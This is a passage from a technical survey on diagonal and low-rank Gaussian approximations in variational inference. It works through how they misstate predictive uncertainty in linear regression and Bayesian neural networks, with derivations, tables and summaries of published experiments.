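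*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves this for Gaussian posteriors. The best diagonal approximation never overstates the variance of a weight, and it understates at least one variance if any weights are correlated. It also understates the entropy, which measures the overall volume of the distribution and for a Gaussian is ½ log det Σ plus a constant. The shortfall in entropy equals the evidence gap.

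That shortfall is the net result of two effects. Shrinking the variances reduces the volume of q, while ignoring the correlations increases it, because a correlated Gaussian fills less space than an uncorrelated one with the same variances. The shrinkage always has the larger effect, but sometimes only slightly, so a small evidence gap does not guarantee accurate variances. Margossian and Saul work out the case in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation. With 1,000 weights and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give diagonal variances that are ten times too small but an evidence gap of only 4 nats, or 0.004 per weight.

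The theorem does not extend to posteriors of other shapes. Margossian and Saul fitted diagonal Gaussians to six non-Gaussian targets, including a disease map of Finland and a model of prostate cancer data, and compared the fitted variances with reference variances, mostly from long simulation runs. Some fitted variances were too large, but the average ratio of reference to fitted variance across parameters was above one for all six targets.

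### Predictions on the training data

A prediction depends on x*ᵀw, a weighted sum of the weights, and the variance of a sum depends on correlations as well as individual variances. Odgers and colleagues therefore asked how the shrinkage affects predictions.

Their analysis starts from the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_P of the exact covariance. These are perpendicular directions in which the posterior varies independently, with variances δ₁, …, δ_P. Let c_rq be the square of the r-th entry of v_q. For any one weight r these numbers add up to one over q, so they act as proportions, and

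1/s_r = Λ_rr = Σ_q c_rq / δ_q,  Σ_rr = Σ_q c_rq δ_q

The best diagonal variance is thus a weighted harmonic mean of the δ's, and the true variance is their arithmetic mean in the same proportions. In the two-weight regression, the δ's are 1/21 and 1, in equal proportions. Their harmonic mean gives a best diagonal variance of 1/11, and their arithmetic mean gives a true variance of 11/21, as before.

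The weight variances shrink because a harmonic mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same values. A harmonic mean also never falls below the smallest of those values, so every s_r is at least as large as the smallest δ. The diagonal approximation therefore has at least as much predictive variance as the exact posterior in the direction where the exact posterior's variance is smallest. With an isotropic prior, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most, their first principal component.

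Odgers and colleagues then compare the two predictive variances in every direction. Let R(v) = vᵀSv / vᵀΣv, so that R is above one where the approximation is too cautious and below one where it is too confident. Over the eigenvectors of the exact posterior, these ratios average exactly one:

(1/P) Σ_q R(v_q) = 1

In the two-weight regression, the ratios are 21/11 and 1/11. Odgers and colleagues derive the rule that the ratios add up to P from the identity tr(ΛS) = P and remark that they have no intuitive explanation for it. One explanation is that rescaling cannot improve an optimal S. The term tr(ΛS) in the divergence is the sum of the P ratios. Multiplying all the variances in S by a common factor c multiplies this sum by c and lowers −log det S by P log c, so the best c is P divided by the sum. For an optimal S, the best c is 1, so the ratios must add up to P.

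In a large model, the rule implies that if the approximation understates the variance in a great many directions, even slightly, it must greatly overstate the variance in the few that remain.

The average over the training inputs follows from the same identity. Since XᵀX = σ²(Λ − αI),

(1/N) Σ_n x_nᵀSx_n = (σ²/N) [ tr(ΛS) − α tr(S) ] = (σ²/N) [ P − α tr(S) ]

The exact posterior obeys the same formula with Σ in place of S. The diagonal approximation shrinks the weight variances, so its trace is smaller and its predictive variance on the training inputs is larger. The excess is (σ²α/N)[tr(Σ) − tr(S)], which is proportional to the total weight variance that the approximation loses.

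Harvey and colleagues prove the same theorem by a different route. The diagonal entries of XᵀX have the same sum as its eigenvalues but are more evenly spread. Under the diagonal approximation, the total training-set variance is the sum of d/(α + d/σ²) over the diagonal entries d. Under the exact posterior, it is the same sum taken over the eigenvalues. Since d/(α + d/σ²) rises more and more slowly as d grows, the more even spread gives the larger total. A diagonal covariance spreads the data's information about a few combinations of weights across all the weights, where it narrows the predictions less.

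The result holds for the average over the training set, but not necessarily for each training input or for averages over other inputs. If test inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, the average predictive variance is proportional to the trace, and the diagonal approximation is too confident, as the traditional view holds. The training-set result applies to any prior that treats the weights as independent, because rescaling each weight by its prior standard deviation makes such a prior isotropic and leaves a diagonal covariance diagonal.

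All these comparisons are with the exact posterior, which can itself be overconfident if a linear model is wrong for the data. In that case, some extra variance may do no harm.

### How the error grows with the number of weights

Suppose a model has P weights with a prior variance of 1, and its data all lie along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and raise the precision in that direction from 1 to 100. For inputs of length one, the exact predictive variance is 0.01 along the data and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Each diagonal entry of the precision matrix is 1 + 99/P.

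With two weights, the diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/50.5, or 0.0198, so the predictive variance is 0.0198 at every input of length one. This is twice the true variance for inputs along the data line and 50 times too small for inputs perpendicular to it. Only inputs within 6 degrees of the data line get too much variance.

With 1,024 weights, the diagonal variance is 0.91, still close to the prior variance. This is 91 times too large along the data, where the true variance has fallen a hundredfold, but only 9% too small in the perpendicular directions. Odgers and colleagues, who use this kind of example with the same two sizes, prove that the diagonal posterior returns to the prior variance as P goes to infinity. The evidence gap grows from 1.6 nats in the small model to 45 in the large one, so the ELBO understates the evidence by factors of 5 and 3 × 10¹⁹, respectively.

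Inspecting the individual weights of the large model would not reveal the problem. The true variance of each weight is 0.999, and the diagonal approximation gives 0.912. The approximation misses a slight negative correlation, about −0.001, between every pair of weights. Across half a million pairs, these correlations account for nearly all the information from the data.

The example has only one informed direction. The table extends it to more, still with 1,024 weights, assuming that the informed directions involve all the weights equally.

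| Informed directions | Diagonal variance | Along the data (true value 0.01) | Across the data (true value 1) | Evidence gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.912 | 91 times too large | 1.1 times too small | 45 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 51 times too large | 2 times too small | 323 |
| 100 | 0.094 | 9 times too large | 11 times too small | 982 |
| 512 | 0.020 | 2 times too large | 50 times too small | 829 |
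| 1,023 | 0.010 | almost exact | 100 times too small | 1.8 |

The diagonal approximation is mainly too cautious when the data inform only a few directions. When they inform nearly all of them, it is nearly right on the data but far too confident in the few remaining directions. The traditional view fits the bottom of the table, while the result of Odgers and colleagues matters most at the top. They argue that neural networks belong near the top because a trained network's loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest.

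How much the excess variance matters depends on the observation noise, which adds to the variance of every prediction. In the top row of the table, for a test input of length one along the data, the diagonal approximation gives a variance of 0.91 before noise instead of 0.01, which is 91 times too large. If the noise variance is 1, the total is 1.91 instead of 1.01, so the error bars are 38% too wide and the expected NLL is only 0.08 higher than it should be. If the noise variance is 0.01, the total is 0.92 instead of 0.02, so the error bars are almost seven times too wide and the expected NLL is 1.4 too high.

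In simulations with 1,024 weights, Odgers and colleagues found that the diagonal posterior scored far worse on such inputs than a prediction from the posterior's peak alone, which has no predictive variance. At inputs perpendicular to the data, it was close to the exact posterior. They saw the same pattern with nonlinear features when they fitted a smooth, oscillating curve using bell-shaped basis functions. With 16 of them, the diagonal approximation matched the exact posterior well. With 1,024, the exact error bars barely changed, but the diagonal ones became much too wide where the data lay.

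### Changing the divergence

*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) shows that a diagonal Gaussian cannot match every measure of a correlated posterior's uncertainty, whichever divergence is minimised. It can match the variances Σ_rr, the precisions Λ_rr or the determinant of Σ, but at most one of the three. Minimising KL(q ‖ p), which is known to favour narrow approximations, matches the precisions, and minimising KL(p ‖ q) matches the variances.

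Correcting the weight variances makes predictions on the training data worse. Larger entries in a diagonal covariance increase the predictive variance at every input, and it was already too large along the data. In the two-weight version of the example, the correct weight variance of 0.505 makes the predictive variance along the data 50 times the correct value, instead of twice. Margossian and colleagues also examine the Rényi divergences, a family between the two forms of KL, and prove that they always give variances between those of the two forms, so they too would widen the predictions further.

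Of the divergences Margossian and colleagues study, only a score-based one gives smaller variances than KL(q ‖ p). It compares the slopes of the two log-densities at points drawn from q. In the example with two weights, their formula gives a diagonal variance of 0.0101, which is almost exactly right along the data. With 1,024 weights it gives 0.102, which is ten times too large along the data and ten times too small across it. These errors are more even than the factors of 91 and 1.1 under KL(q ‖ p), but they are still large. Margossian and colleagues also warn that this divergence drives variances to zero for some other posteriors.

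### Low-rank plus diagonal covariances

Adding VVᵀ to the diagonal matrix D, where V has k columns, lets q represent some of the correlations. *Gaussian variational approximation with a factor covariance structure* (2017) develops general methods for fitting the resulting covariance, S = VVᵀ + D, which statisticians know from factor analysis. *Batch, match, and patch* (2024) uses the same form in a score-based method, and repeatedly compresses a larger covariance into that form with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm for factor analysis. The best V and D generally have no closed formula, so software has to find them by iteration.

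Harvey and colleagues obtain a closed formula for the narrower form described earlier, in which k chosen weights have no diagonal term. This form is less general than VVᵀ + D, although they describe it as involving no loss of generality. With three weights and k = 1, it has five free numbers, one fewer than VVᵀ + D. If each of the three weights has variance 2 and each pair has covariance 1, VVᵀ + D can represent the posterior exactly, with V a column of ones and D the identity matrix. The narrower form cannot, because it makes the other two weights uncorrelated once the chosen weight is fixed, and in this posterior they still have a covariance of ½.

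Within the narrower form, the solution has a simple description. Call the k chosen weights group 1 and the rest group 2. The best approximation reproduces the exact joint distribution of group 1 and the exact way in which the average of group 2 depends on group 1. It errs only in the uncertainty that group 2 retains once group 1 is known. There it applies the diagonal solution, with variances 1/Λ_rr, so the evidence gap is the same expression as before, restricted to group 2:

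log p(D) − ELBO = ½ ( Σ_{r in group 2} log Λ_rr − log det Λ₂₂ )

where Λ₂₂ is the block of the precision matrix that belongs to group 2. Harvey and colleagues use this structure to prove that the approximation again overstates the average predictive variance on the training data. All the terms that involve group 1 cancel, and the theorem for diagonal covariances settles what is left.

The conclusion also holds for the general form VVᵀ + D. To show this, let E = Λ − S⁻¹ be the error in the precision matrix.

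1. A small change dS in the covariance changes the divergence by ½ tr(E dS). At the optimum, no small change in V or D can lower it. Varying V gives EV = 0, and varying the diagonal gives E_rr = 0 wherever D_rr is positive.
2. It follows that ES = EVVᵀ + ED = ED. The trace of ED is the sum of E_rr D_rr, and every term is zero. Since ΛS = I + ES, this gives tr(ΛS) = P.
3. Transposing ES = ED gives SE = DE, so SES = DED. Its trace is the sum of D_rr² E_rr, which is zero as well.
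4. The trace of the inverse is a convex function of a positive definite matrix, so it lies above its tangent at S⁻¹. This means tr(Σ) ≥ tr(S) − tr(SES) = tr(S).

So tr(ΛS) is still P, and the trace of S is still no larger than that of Σ. The calculation for the training data required only these two facts. With any isotropic prior, such as the identity, a low-rank plus diagonal covariance therefore has too much predictive variance on the training inputs unless it matches the exact posterior. The argument also covers the narrower form, because that form leaves V free and only fixes some entries of D at zero.

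An isotropic covariance has the same fault, usually more severely. Its single variance is P/tr(Λ), the harmonic mean of all the δ's. This again gives tr(ΛS) = P. The trace of S is never larger than in the diagonal case, so the training-set variance is never smaller.

### Why a pure low-rank covariance errs the other way

With a pure low-rank covariance, VVᵀ plus a tiny fixed diagonal ε, fitting can change the variance only within the span of V's k columns. Every direction orthogonal to those columns has variance ε, whatever the data imply. The covariance therefore can't be rescaled as a whole, and the rule that the ratios average one no longer applies.

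The optimisation also puts the columns of V in the wrong directions for this purpose. As Harvey and colleagues stress, this form cannot represent uncertainty outside its chosen subspace. The result of Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner in the previous section shows that the best V covers the k directions of largest posterior variance. With an isotropic prior, those are the directions about which the data were least informative. The directions in which the training inputs vary most come last and usually get no column.

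In the two-weight example with one column and ε = 10⁻⁶, the approximation has the correct variance of 1 in the direction across the data. Along the data, its variance is 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.01, which is 10,000 times too small. With 1,024 weights and ten columns, ten of the 1,023 uninformed directions keep their variance of 1, and the variance in the other 1,013 falls to 10⁻⁶. The approximation is far too confident almost everywhere, and the evidence gap is about 6,500 nats, compared with 45 for a plain diagonal.

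Harvey and colleagues prove the general result for their own version of the form, in which the k chosen weights again have no diagonal term. The approximation understates the total predictive variance on the training data if ε is below a threshold, which is the average variance of the remaining weights given the chosen ones, weighted by how strongly the inputs involve them. The sign of the error therefore depends on ε. If ε is free to adapt, it grows until the predictions on the data are too cautious, and if it stays near zero, they are too confident. The same difference in sign appears in the noise and signal variances when the ELBO also selects those.

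### Rank in the covariance and rank in the precision

For a posterior like the one in the example, adding columns to the covariance improves the approximation slowly. With 1,024 weights and the form of Harvey and colleagues, ten columns reduce the predictive variance along the data from 0.91 to 0.90 and the evidence gap from 45 nats to 44.5. With 512 columns, the variance is 0.46, which is 46 times too large, and the gap is 21.7 nats. Even with 1,000 columns, the variance is 2.4 times too large. An exact match requires 1,023 columns, both in this form and in the more general VVᵀ + D.

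This is because, as the previous section explained, data make the precision low-rank plus diagonal, not the covariance. In the example, all the inputs share one direction, so a single column in the precision's low-rank factor reproduces the posterior exactly, however many weights there are.

The advantage reverses at the bottom of the table, where the data inform 1,023 directions and leave one free. The covariance needs only one column there, while the precision would need 1,023. A network with many more weights than training examples is closer to the top of the table, at least to the extent that its outputs change linearly with the weights near their trained values.

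Real training sets usually have too many examples to keep a column for each, so the precision needs compressing too. Lambert, Bonnabel and Bach (2023), in *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)*, process one training example at a time and after each one compress the precision back to k columns plus a diagonal. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal means stays the same if one inverts both covariances and swaps the arguments, so finding the best low-rank plus diagonal precision is an ordinary factor-analysis problem in which Λ takes the place of the data's covariance matrix. One to three rounds of the EM algorithm per example may be enough, and both time and memory grow linearly with P. Lambert and colleagues criticise SLANG for truncating the low-rank part first and correcting the diagonal afterwards, which in their view misses the interaction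 between the two.

A compressed precision still makes predictions too cautious. The best fit in this family matches every diagonal entry Λ_rr exactly, and an argument like the one above gives tr(ΛS) = P and tr(S) ≤ tr(Σ). With an isotropic prior, the average predictive variance on the training data is therefore too large until k is high enough to capture every direction the data informed. If the inputs lie close to a few directions, as in the example, a small k already removes most of the excess.

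## Do the same errors appear in real neural networks?

In small networks, a diagonal covariance causes the same two errors as in linear regression. Predictions are too uncertain at the data and too confident away from them. In very wide networks, the average prediction can also fail to fit the data, which does not happen in linear models. Researchers disagree about whether depth removes these problems, partly because they have tested networks of very different sizes and measured different things.

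The dispute goes back to 1992, when David MacKay dismissed the diagonal approximation for neural networks as "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) trace a long-standing distrust of diagonal covariances to this sentence and argue that MacKay's claim does not hold for deep networks. His own networks were very small. MacKay also found that error bars widened away from the data only with a full covariance. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) say that he did not explain this in detail, and they provide an explanation for networks with a single hidden layer.

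### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose the training inputs form two clusters with a gap between them. A good model should be less certain in the gap than at the clusters. Foong and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) cannot be much less certain there if its weights have a diagonal Gaussian distribution. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, so that the line between them passes through it. At any point r on that line that is closer to the origin than both p and q,

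Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The bound also holds if the line crosses one of the planes x_d = 0 at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. If the predictive variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it cannot exceed 0.02 on this part of the gap. The theorem covers every diagonal Gaussian, so changing the prior, objective or optimiser does not remove the bound.

The proof starts from the network's output, f(x) = Σ w_i h_i(x) + b, where h_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i. With the first-layer weights held fixed and the output weights independent,

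Var f(x) = Σ Var(w_i) h_i(x)² + Var(b)

Each h_i(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so it is a convex function of x. The sum is also convex, so on a line segment it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. Uncertainty in the first-layer weights adds the term Σ E[w_i]² Var(h_i(x)), which is not convex. Foong and colleagues show that this term still satisfies a weaker restriction, which is why the final bound is a sum.

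Correlations between weights would remove the restriction. For example, suppose three hidden units compute max(0, x + 1), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), and their output weights are t, −2t and t, where t is random with variance 1. The output is a triangular bump of height t, with variance 1 at x = 0 and variance 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. If the three weights keep their variances of 1, 4 and 1 but become independent, the variance stays at 1 at x = 0 but rises from 0 to 8 at x = 1. Independent weights cannot cancel one another at the right-hand cluster, so the output cannot have variance in the gap without also having variance there.

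This limitation would matter little if the exact posterior shared it, as in ordinary linear regression, where the exact predictive variance is also convex. Foong and colleagues therefore compared the diagonal approximation with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and a Gaussian process. HMC is a simulation method whose samples follow the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. A Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity, and for regression the Gaussian process has an exact posterior. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data and a network of 50 hidden units, the two references almost coincided. Both were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than at the data, while the diagonal approximation was equally confident in both places.

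*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* compares full and diagonal covariances in a network with 50 tanh units, trained on data from two stretches of a sine wave. Variational inference with a full covariance widened the error bars in the gap between the stretches, although they were slightly too wide at the data. With a diagonal covariance, the error bars had about the same width everywhere. The paper also tests real regression data, holding out the middle third of the examples along one input dimension as the test set. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, diagonal variational inference did about as badly as an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty, which scored dozens or hundreds of nats per example worse than linearised Laplace. On the usual random test splits, diagonal variational inference and linearised Laplace were the two best methods, so the standard benchmark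 did not reveal the problem.

The theorem restricts error bars only between regions of data, so error bars that widen beyond the outer edge of the data do not contradict it. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, which fits a diagonal Gaussian without the ELBO, reports such widening in a network of 83 weights. Over 20 seeds, its median NLL outside the training range was 0.80, compared with 4.05 for a network trained with AdamW. The training data had no gap, so the experiment did not test uncertainty between regions of data.

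### Does a second hidden layer help?

With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network with a diagonal Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function together, over a bounded region of inputs. Their construction makes all the weights up to the second hidden layer almost certain. One unit in that layer computes the desired mean, up to a constant. Another computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes the desired variance. Because this one weight produces all the predictive variance, it doesn't need to be correlated with any other.

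Training does not necessarily find such a solution. Foong and colleagues fitted networks of several depths, with 50 units per layer, and compared their standard deviations with those of the limiting Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through both clusters. The diagonal approximation was often ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat too cautious at them, and adding layers did not help. They then started training from a diagonal Gaussian that had the right mean and variance, including the extra uncertainty in the gap. Maximising the ELBO removed that extra uncertainty, even though a diagonal Gaussian could represent it.

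They also measured the practical effect on active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next. They used the naval dataset, which has 14 input features and 11,934 examples. Each model started with five random examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. The table compares the resulting test errors (root mean squared error) with the errors when the added examples were chosen at random. A model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1.

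| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Diagonal, chosen | Diagonal, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by the diagonal approximation's uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random. The naval inputs form clusters, and this method never selected an example from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others. Adding layers reduced the harm, but even with four layers the uncertainty was almost useless. The Gaussian process cut its error by about two thirds at every depth.

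### Depth as a substitute for correlations

Farquhar and colleagues use similar mathematics but reach a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that the distribution over functions is what matters, and that a deep network can produce a complicated one from independent weights. They start with linear networks, whose layers multiply into a single matrix W. With two layers, W = AB, entries of W in the same row share entries of A, and entries in the same column share entries of B, so they can be correlated even if all entries of A and B are independent. Entries of W that are in different rows and different columns remain uncorrelated. With a third layer, W = ABG, every entry of W depends on every entry of B, so any two of them can be correlated.

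The Kronecker-factored covariance described earlier is a special case. If A and G are fixed and the entries of B are independent with variance 1, then

Cov(W_ij, W_kl) = (AAᵀ)_ik (GᵀG)_jl

Three layers with diagonal covariances are therefore at least as expressive as one layer with a Kronecker-factored covariance. They cannot reproduce every full covariance, which has far more free parameters. Farquhar and colleagues extend part of the argument to networks with leaky ReLU units, which are linear within small regions of the input space, but there they prove only that correlations between all pairs can arise.

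They also prove a stronger version of the universality result. With two hidden layers and unlimited width, a diagonal Gaussian can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not just its mean and variance. But they warn that this may require very wide layers and very small weight variances, both of which could make the ELBO very low. Variational inference would then converge to a worse solution, as it did in the experiment that started from the right answer.

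Farquhar and colleagues used HMC to sample the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers, trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They fitted a full Gaussian and the best diagonal Gaussian to one mode (peak) of each posterior and measured the difference between them, which was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth. This is direct evidence that deep networks have nearly diagonal modes, but it has three weaknesses. Every chain started from the solution of diagonal variational inference, which favours modes that suit a diagonal covariance. Each run gave about as many samples as there were weights, too few to estimate a full covariance matrix reliably. With ReLU units, accuracy also dropped from 99% in shallow networks to 75% with ten layers, so the samples from the deepest networks are doubtful.

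A small distance between the two Gaussians also does not guarantee accurate predictions. In the previous section's regression with 1,024 weights and one informed direction, the diagonal approximation is badly wrong along the data. Yet KL(full ‖ diagonal), the divergence that Farquhar and colleagues measured, would be only 4 nats, compared with 45 for the divergence that variational inference minimises.

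Their other tests compare scores. On Iris, a set of 150 flowers, a full covariance gave a lower NLL than a diagonal one in networks with one hidden layer, and the two scored about the same in deeper networks. These networks had four units per layer, and the comparison used the ten best of 100 training runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SWAG scored the same with its low-rank part as without it. Farquhar and colleagues describe the published results on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, as similar for diagonal and richer covariances. The accuracies are similar, but adding the low-rank part to SWAG more than halved the ECE, from 0.046 to 0.020 in one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 in another. SWAG does not maximise an ELBO, so the SWAG results are weak evidence about diagonal variational inference.

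Farquhar and colleagues also raise fair objections to Foong and colleagues' theorem. The theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and to particular lines through the input space. It also becomes weak with many input features, because the bound for a general point adds up the variances at all the corners of a surrounding box. Ten features give 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance in the middle to be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. Foong and colleagues' experiments used small datasets and networks of at most modest size, whereas people use diagonal covariances mostly in large classifiers.

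To show that depth can help in a gap between data points, Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units on 1,500 points in two clusters. Its error bars widened in the gap, though less than those of HMC. But the researchers had tried temperatures between 0.1 and 100 to balance the prior against the data, and the network shown used 65. This shows that a deep diagonal network can express uncertainty between the clusters, but not that the ordinary ELBO will produce it. Farquhar says in his later thesis that the work does not show that variational inference finds the good diagonal posteriors.

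He also attributes some failures in large networks to the optimiser. Samples from a Gaussian in many dimensions almost all lie in a thin shell far from the mean. With a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.01 for each, the typical distance from the mean is 10. Gradients computed from such samples are noisy, which can stop training from reaching a good solution even if that solution has a higher ELBO.

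### Why very wide networks can ignore the data

In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that, for any fixed dataset, the predictions of the best diagonal Gaussian posterior converge to those of the prior as the number of units in each hidden layer, M, goes to infinity. Because the result is about the best diagonal posterior, it does not depend on the optimiser. It holds for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with independent standard Gaussian priors and Gaussian observation noise of fixed variance. The activation function φ must be odd, meaning that φ(−a) = −φ(a), and must not be too steep. Tanh qualifies, and so does the sigmoid, which is odd apart from a constant. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of a Gaussian process conditioned on the data.

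With one hidden layer, the output is f(x) = (1/√M) Σ w_i φ(a_i(x)), where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i. The proof has three steps.

1. Under a diagonal Gaussian, the average output is (1/√M) Σ E[w_i] E[φ(a_i(x))]. Since φ is odd, E[φ(a_i(x))] is zero if the unit's incoming weights have mean zero. A unit therefore contributes to the average only if its incoming and outgoing weights have both moved away from zero. The divergence from the prior limits this movement, because it is at least half the sum of the squared means. With d input features, this gives |E f(x)| ≤ (2/√M)(1 + ‖x‖/√d) KL(q ‖ p(w)).
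2. The prior is itself a diagonal Gaussian, so the best q must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. But q can improve the fit to a fixed dataset only by a limited amount, and the divergence cannot exceed that improvement. The limit does not depend on M, so the average output shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√M.
3. A longer argument of the same kind shows that the variance of the output returns to its prior value. With Gaussian noise, the fit depends only on the mean and variance of the output, so in the limit q fits no better than the prior. The divergence must then go to zero as well.

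Unlike in linear regression, the average prediction is wrong as well as the variances, so the network underfits.

The width at which the effect appears depends on the amount of data. Coker and colleagues can guarantee the effect if the width M grows faster than N^(L+1), where N is the number of training examples and L is the number of hidden layers. With 1,000 examples, that means a width well above a million for one hidden layer and a billion for two, which no ordinary network has. In their experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two training points whose targets were −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of zero once the width exceeded 1,000. On several small datasets, including two real ones, the test error of tanh networks rose steadily with width.

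The theorem does not hold for ReLU networks. The average output of a ReLU unit under the prior is positive and depends on x, so a network can use it without changing any incoming weights. If each of the M hidden units has an output weight with mean 1/√M, the total divergence from the prior is half a nat however wide the network is, yet the average prediction varies with x. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that this prediction fits well, and show that the best diagonal posterior for that dataset does not revert to the prior. On another dataset, a ReLU network about four million units wide still ended up close to the prior. Wider ReLU networks fitted the data worse on all the datasets they tried, although it was not always clear that the prior was the reason.

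For classification with a logistic likelihood, the mean and variance of the network's output still revert to their prior values. Coker and colleagues conjecture that the whole output distribution does too.

Odgers and colleagues looked for a related effect at ordinary widths. They used IVON to train two networks of depth 2, with 16 and 512 units per layer, on noisy samples from a sine curve. Both fitted the curve reasonably well on average, but the wider network had much larger error bars where the data lay, as the linear theory predicts when the number of weights grows and the data stay the same. They call the evidence preliminary. The experiment has no exact posterior for comparison, so some of the increase in the error bars might come from the wider model itself rather than from the approximation.

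### Symmetry and redundant weights

Neural networks have symmetries that linear regression lacks. Exchanging two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. Reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit also leaves every prediction unchanged. A network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units therefore has 50! × 2⁵⁰ equivalent versions of any typical weight setting, about 3 × 10⁷⁹. The usual priors assign the same density to all of them, so the exact posterior contains a copy of every mode for each version.

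Fitting a Gaussian to only one copy doesn't make predictions worse, because the other copies predict the same. But if the copies are well separated, even a perfect fit to one of them leaves the ELBO below the log evidence by the logarithm of the number of copies, which is 183 nats for 50 units and 433 for 100.

Sign symmetry also helps to explain why wide tanh networks revert to the prior. Under the exact posterior, every weight into or out of a hidden unit has mean zero, because reversing the signs of all that unit's weights leaves the probability unchanged. The network's learning is therefore held entirely in the dependence between weights, such as a tendency for a unit's incoming and outgoing weights to have the same sign. A diagonal Gaussian cannot represent this dependence. It can fit the data only by shifting the means of each unit's weights away from zero, towards one of the two sign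 settings, which increases the divergence from the prior. In a very wide network, each unit contributes so little to the output that the improvement in fit no longer outweighs this increase.

Overparameterization, having more weights than the data can determine, is a further problem. If two hidden units compute the same feature h, their contribution is (w₁ + w₂)h, so the data constrain only the sum of the weights, as in the two-weight regression from the first section. A network with one output, P weights and N training examples has at least P − N directions in weight space along which small changes from the trained weights leave its training predictions unchanged to first order. Most of these directions mix many weights, so a diagonal covariance cannot be wide along them and narrow across them.

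Training can resolve the conflict by switching units off. Coker and colleagues cite work from 2017 on this effect, called over-pruning, in which a unit's outgoing weight settles close to zero and its incoming weights return to the prior. Under a standard Gaussian prior, an outgoing weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the divergence. Keeping 100 incoming weights at a standard deviation of 0.5 adds 32 nats, even if their means are zero. The ELBO is therefore higher with the unit switched off, unless keeping it active improves the fit by more than the difference.

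But redundancy also means that training can reach more solutions. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 1993 conjecture by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp that a network trained with a diagonal covariance will move towards solutions where the restriction does least harm. Farquhar's team found nearly diagonal modes in deep networks, which fits the conjecture, as does the fact that they started their chains from a diagonal solution.

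### Full and diagonal covariances in the same trained network

The cleanest way to compare covariances is to keep the trained weights fixed. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) did this with the Laplace approximation in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. They used eight small classification tasks and networks with two hidden layers of 50 tanh units. They replaced each trained network with its linear approximation and computed predictions from either the full covariance or a diagonal one, choosing the prior variance for each on validation data. In a second version, they refined the Laplace approximation with variational inference on the linearised model. The table gives the test NLL.

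| Dataset | Ordinary network | Full | Diagonal | Full, refined | Diagonal, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Cancer | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Ionosphere | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Glass | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.420 | 0.428 | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| Waveform | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.335 | 0.364 |
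| Digits | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Satellite | 0.230 | 0.241 | 0.327 | 0.227 | 0.248 |

Before refinement, the full covariance scored better than the diagonal one on every dataset, by a wide margin on vehicle, digits and satellite. These networks have two hidden layers, so that much depth is not enough to make the covariance unimportant. The diagonal Laplace covariance sets each variance to 1/Λ_rr, the same formula as the best diagonal approximation in linear regression. Excessive variance would therefore explain its poor scores on test data similar to the training data, but we cannot tell from NLL alone whether the variance is too large or too small.

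Refinement removed most of the difference, and the diagonal version then did as well or better on four of the eight datasets. The ordinary network, which has no weight uncertainty, remained close to the best on most of them and was clearly best on digits, so on tasks like these a poor covariance can give worse results than using none.

### Monte Carlo posteriors of larger networks

Foong and colleagues compared predictive variances with those from HMC only in networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units, because they had difficulty ensuring that HMC converged in larger ones. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used HMC on networks of practical design. In his thesis, Farquhar used its publicly available samples to look for correlations in a 20-layer residual network trained on small photographs and in a recurrent network trained on film reviews.

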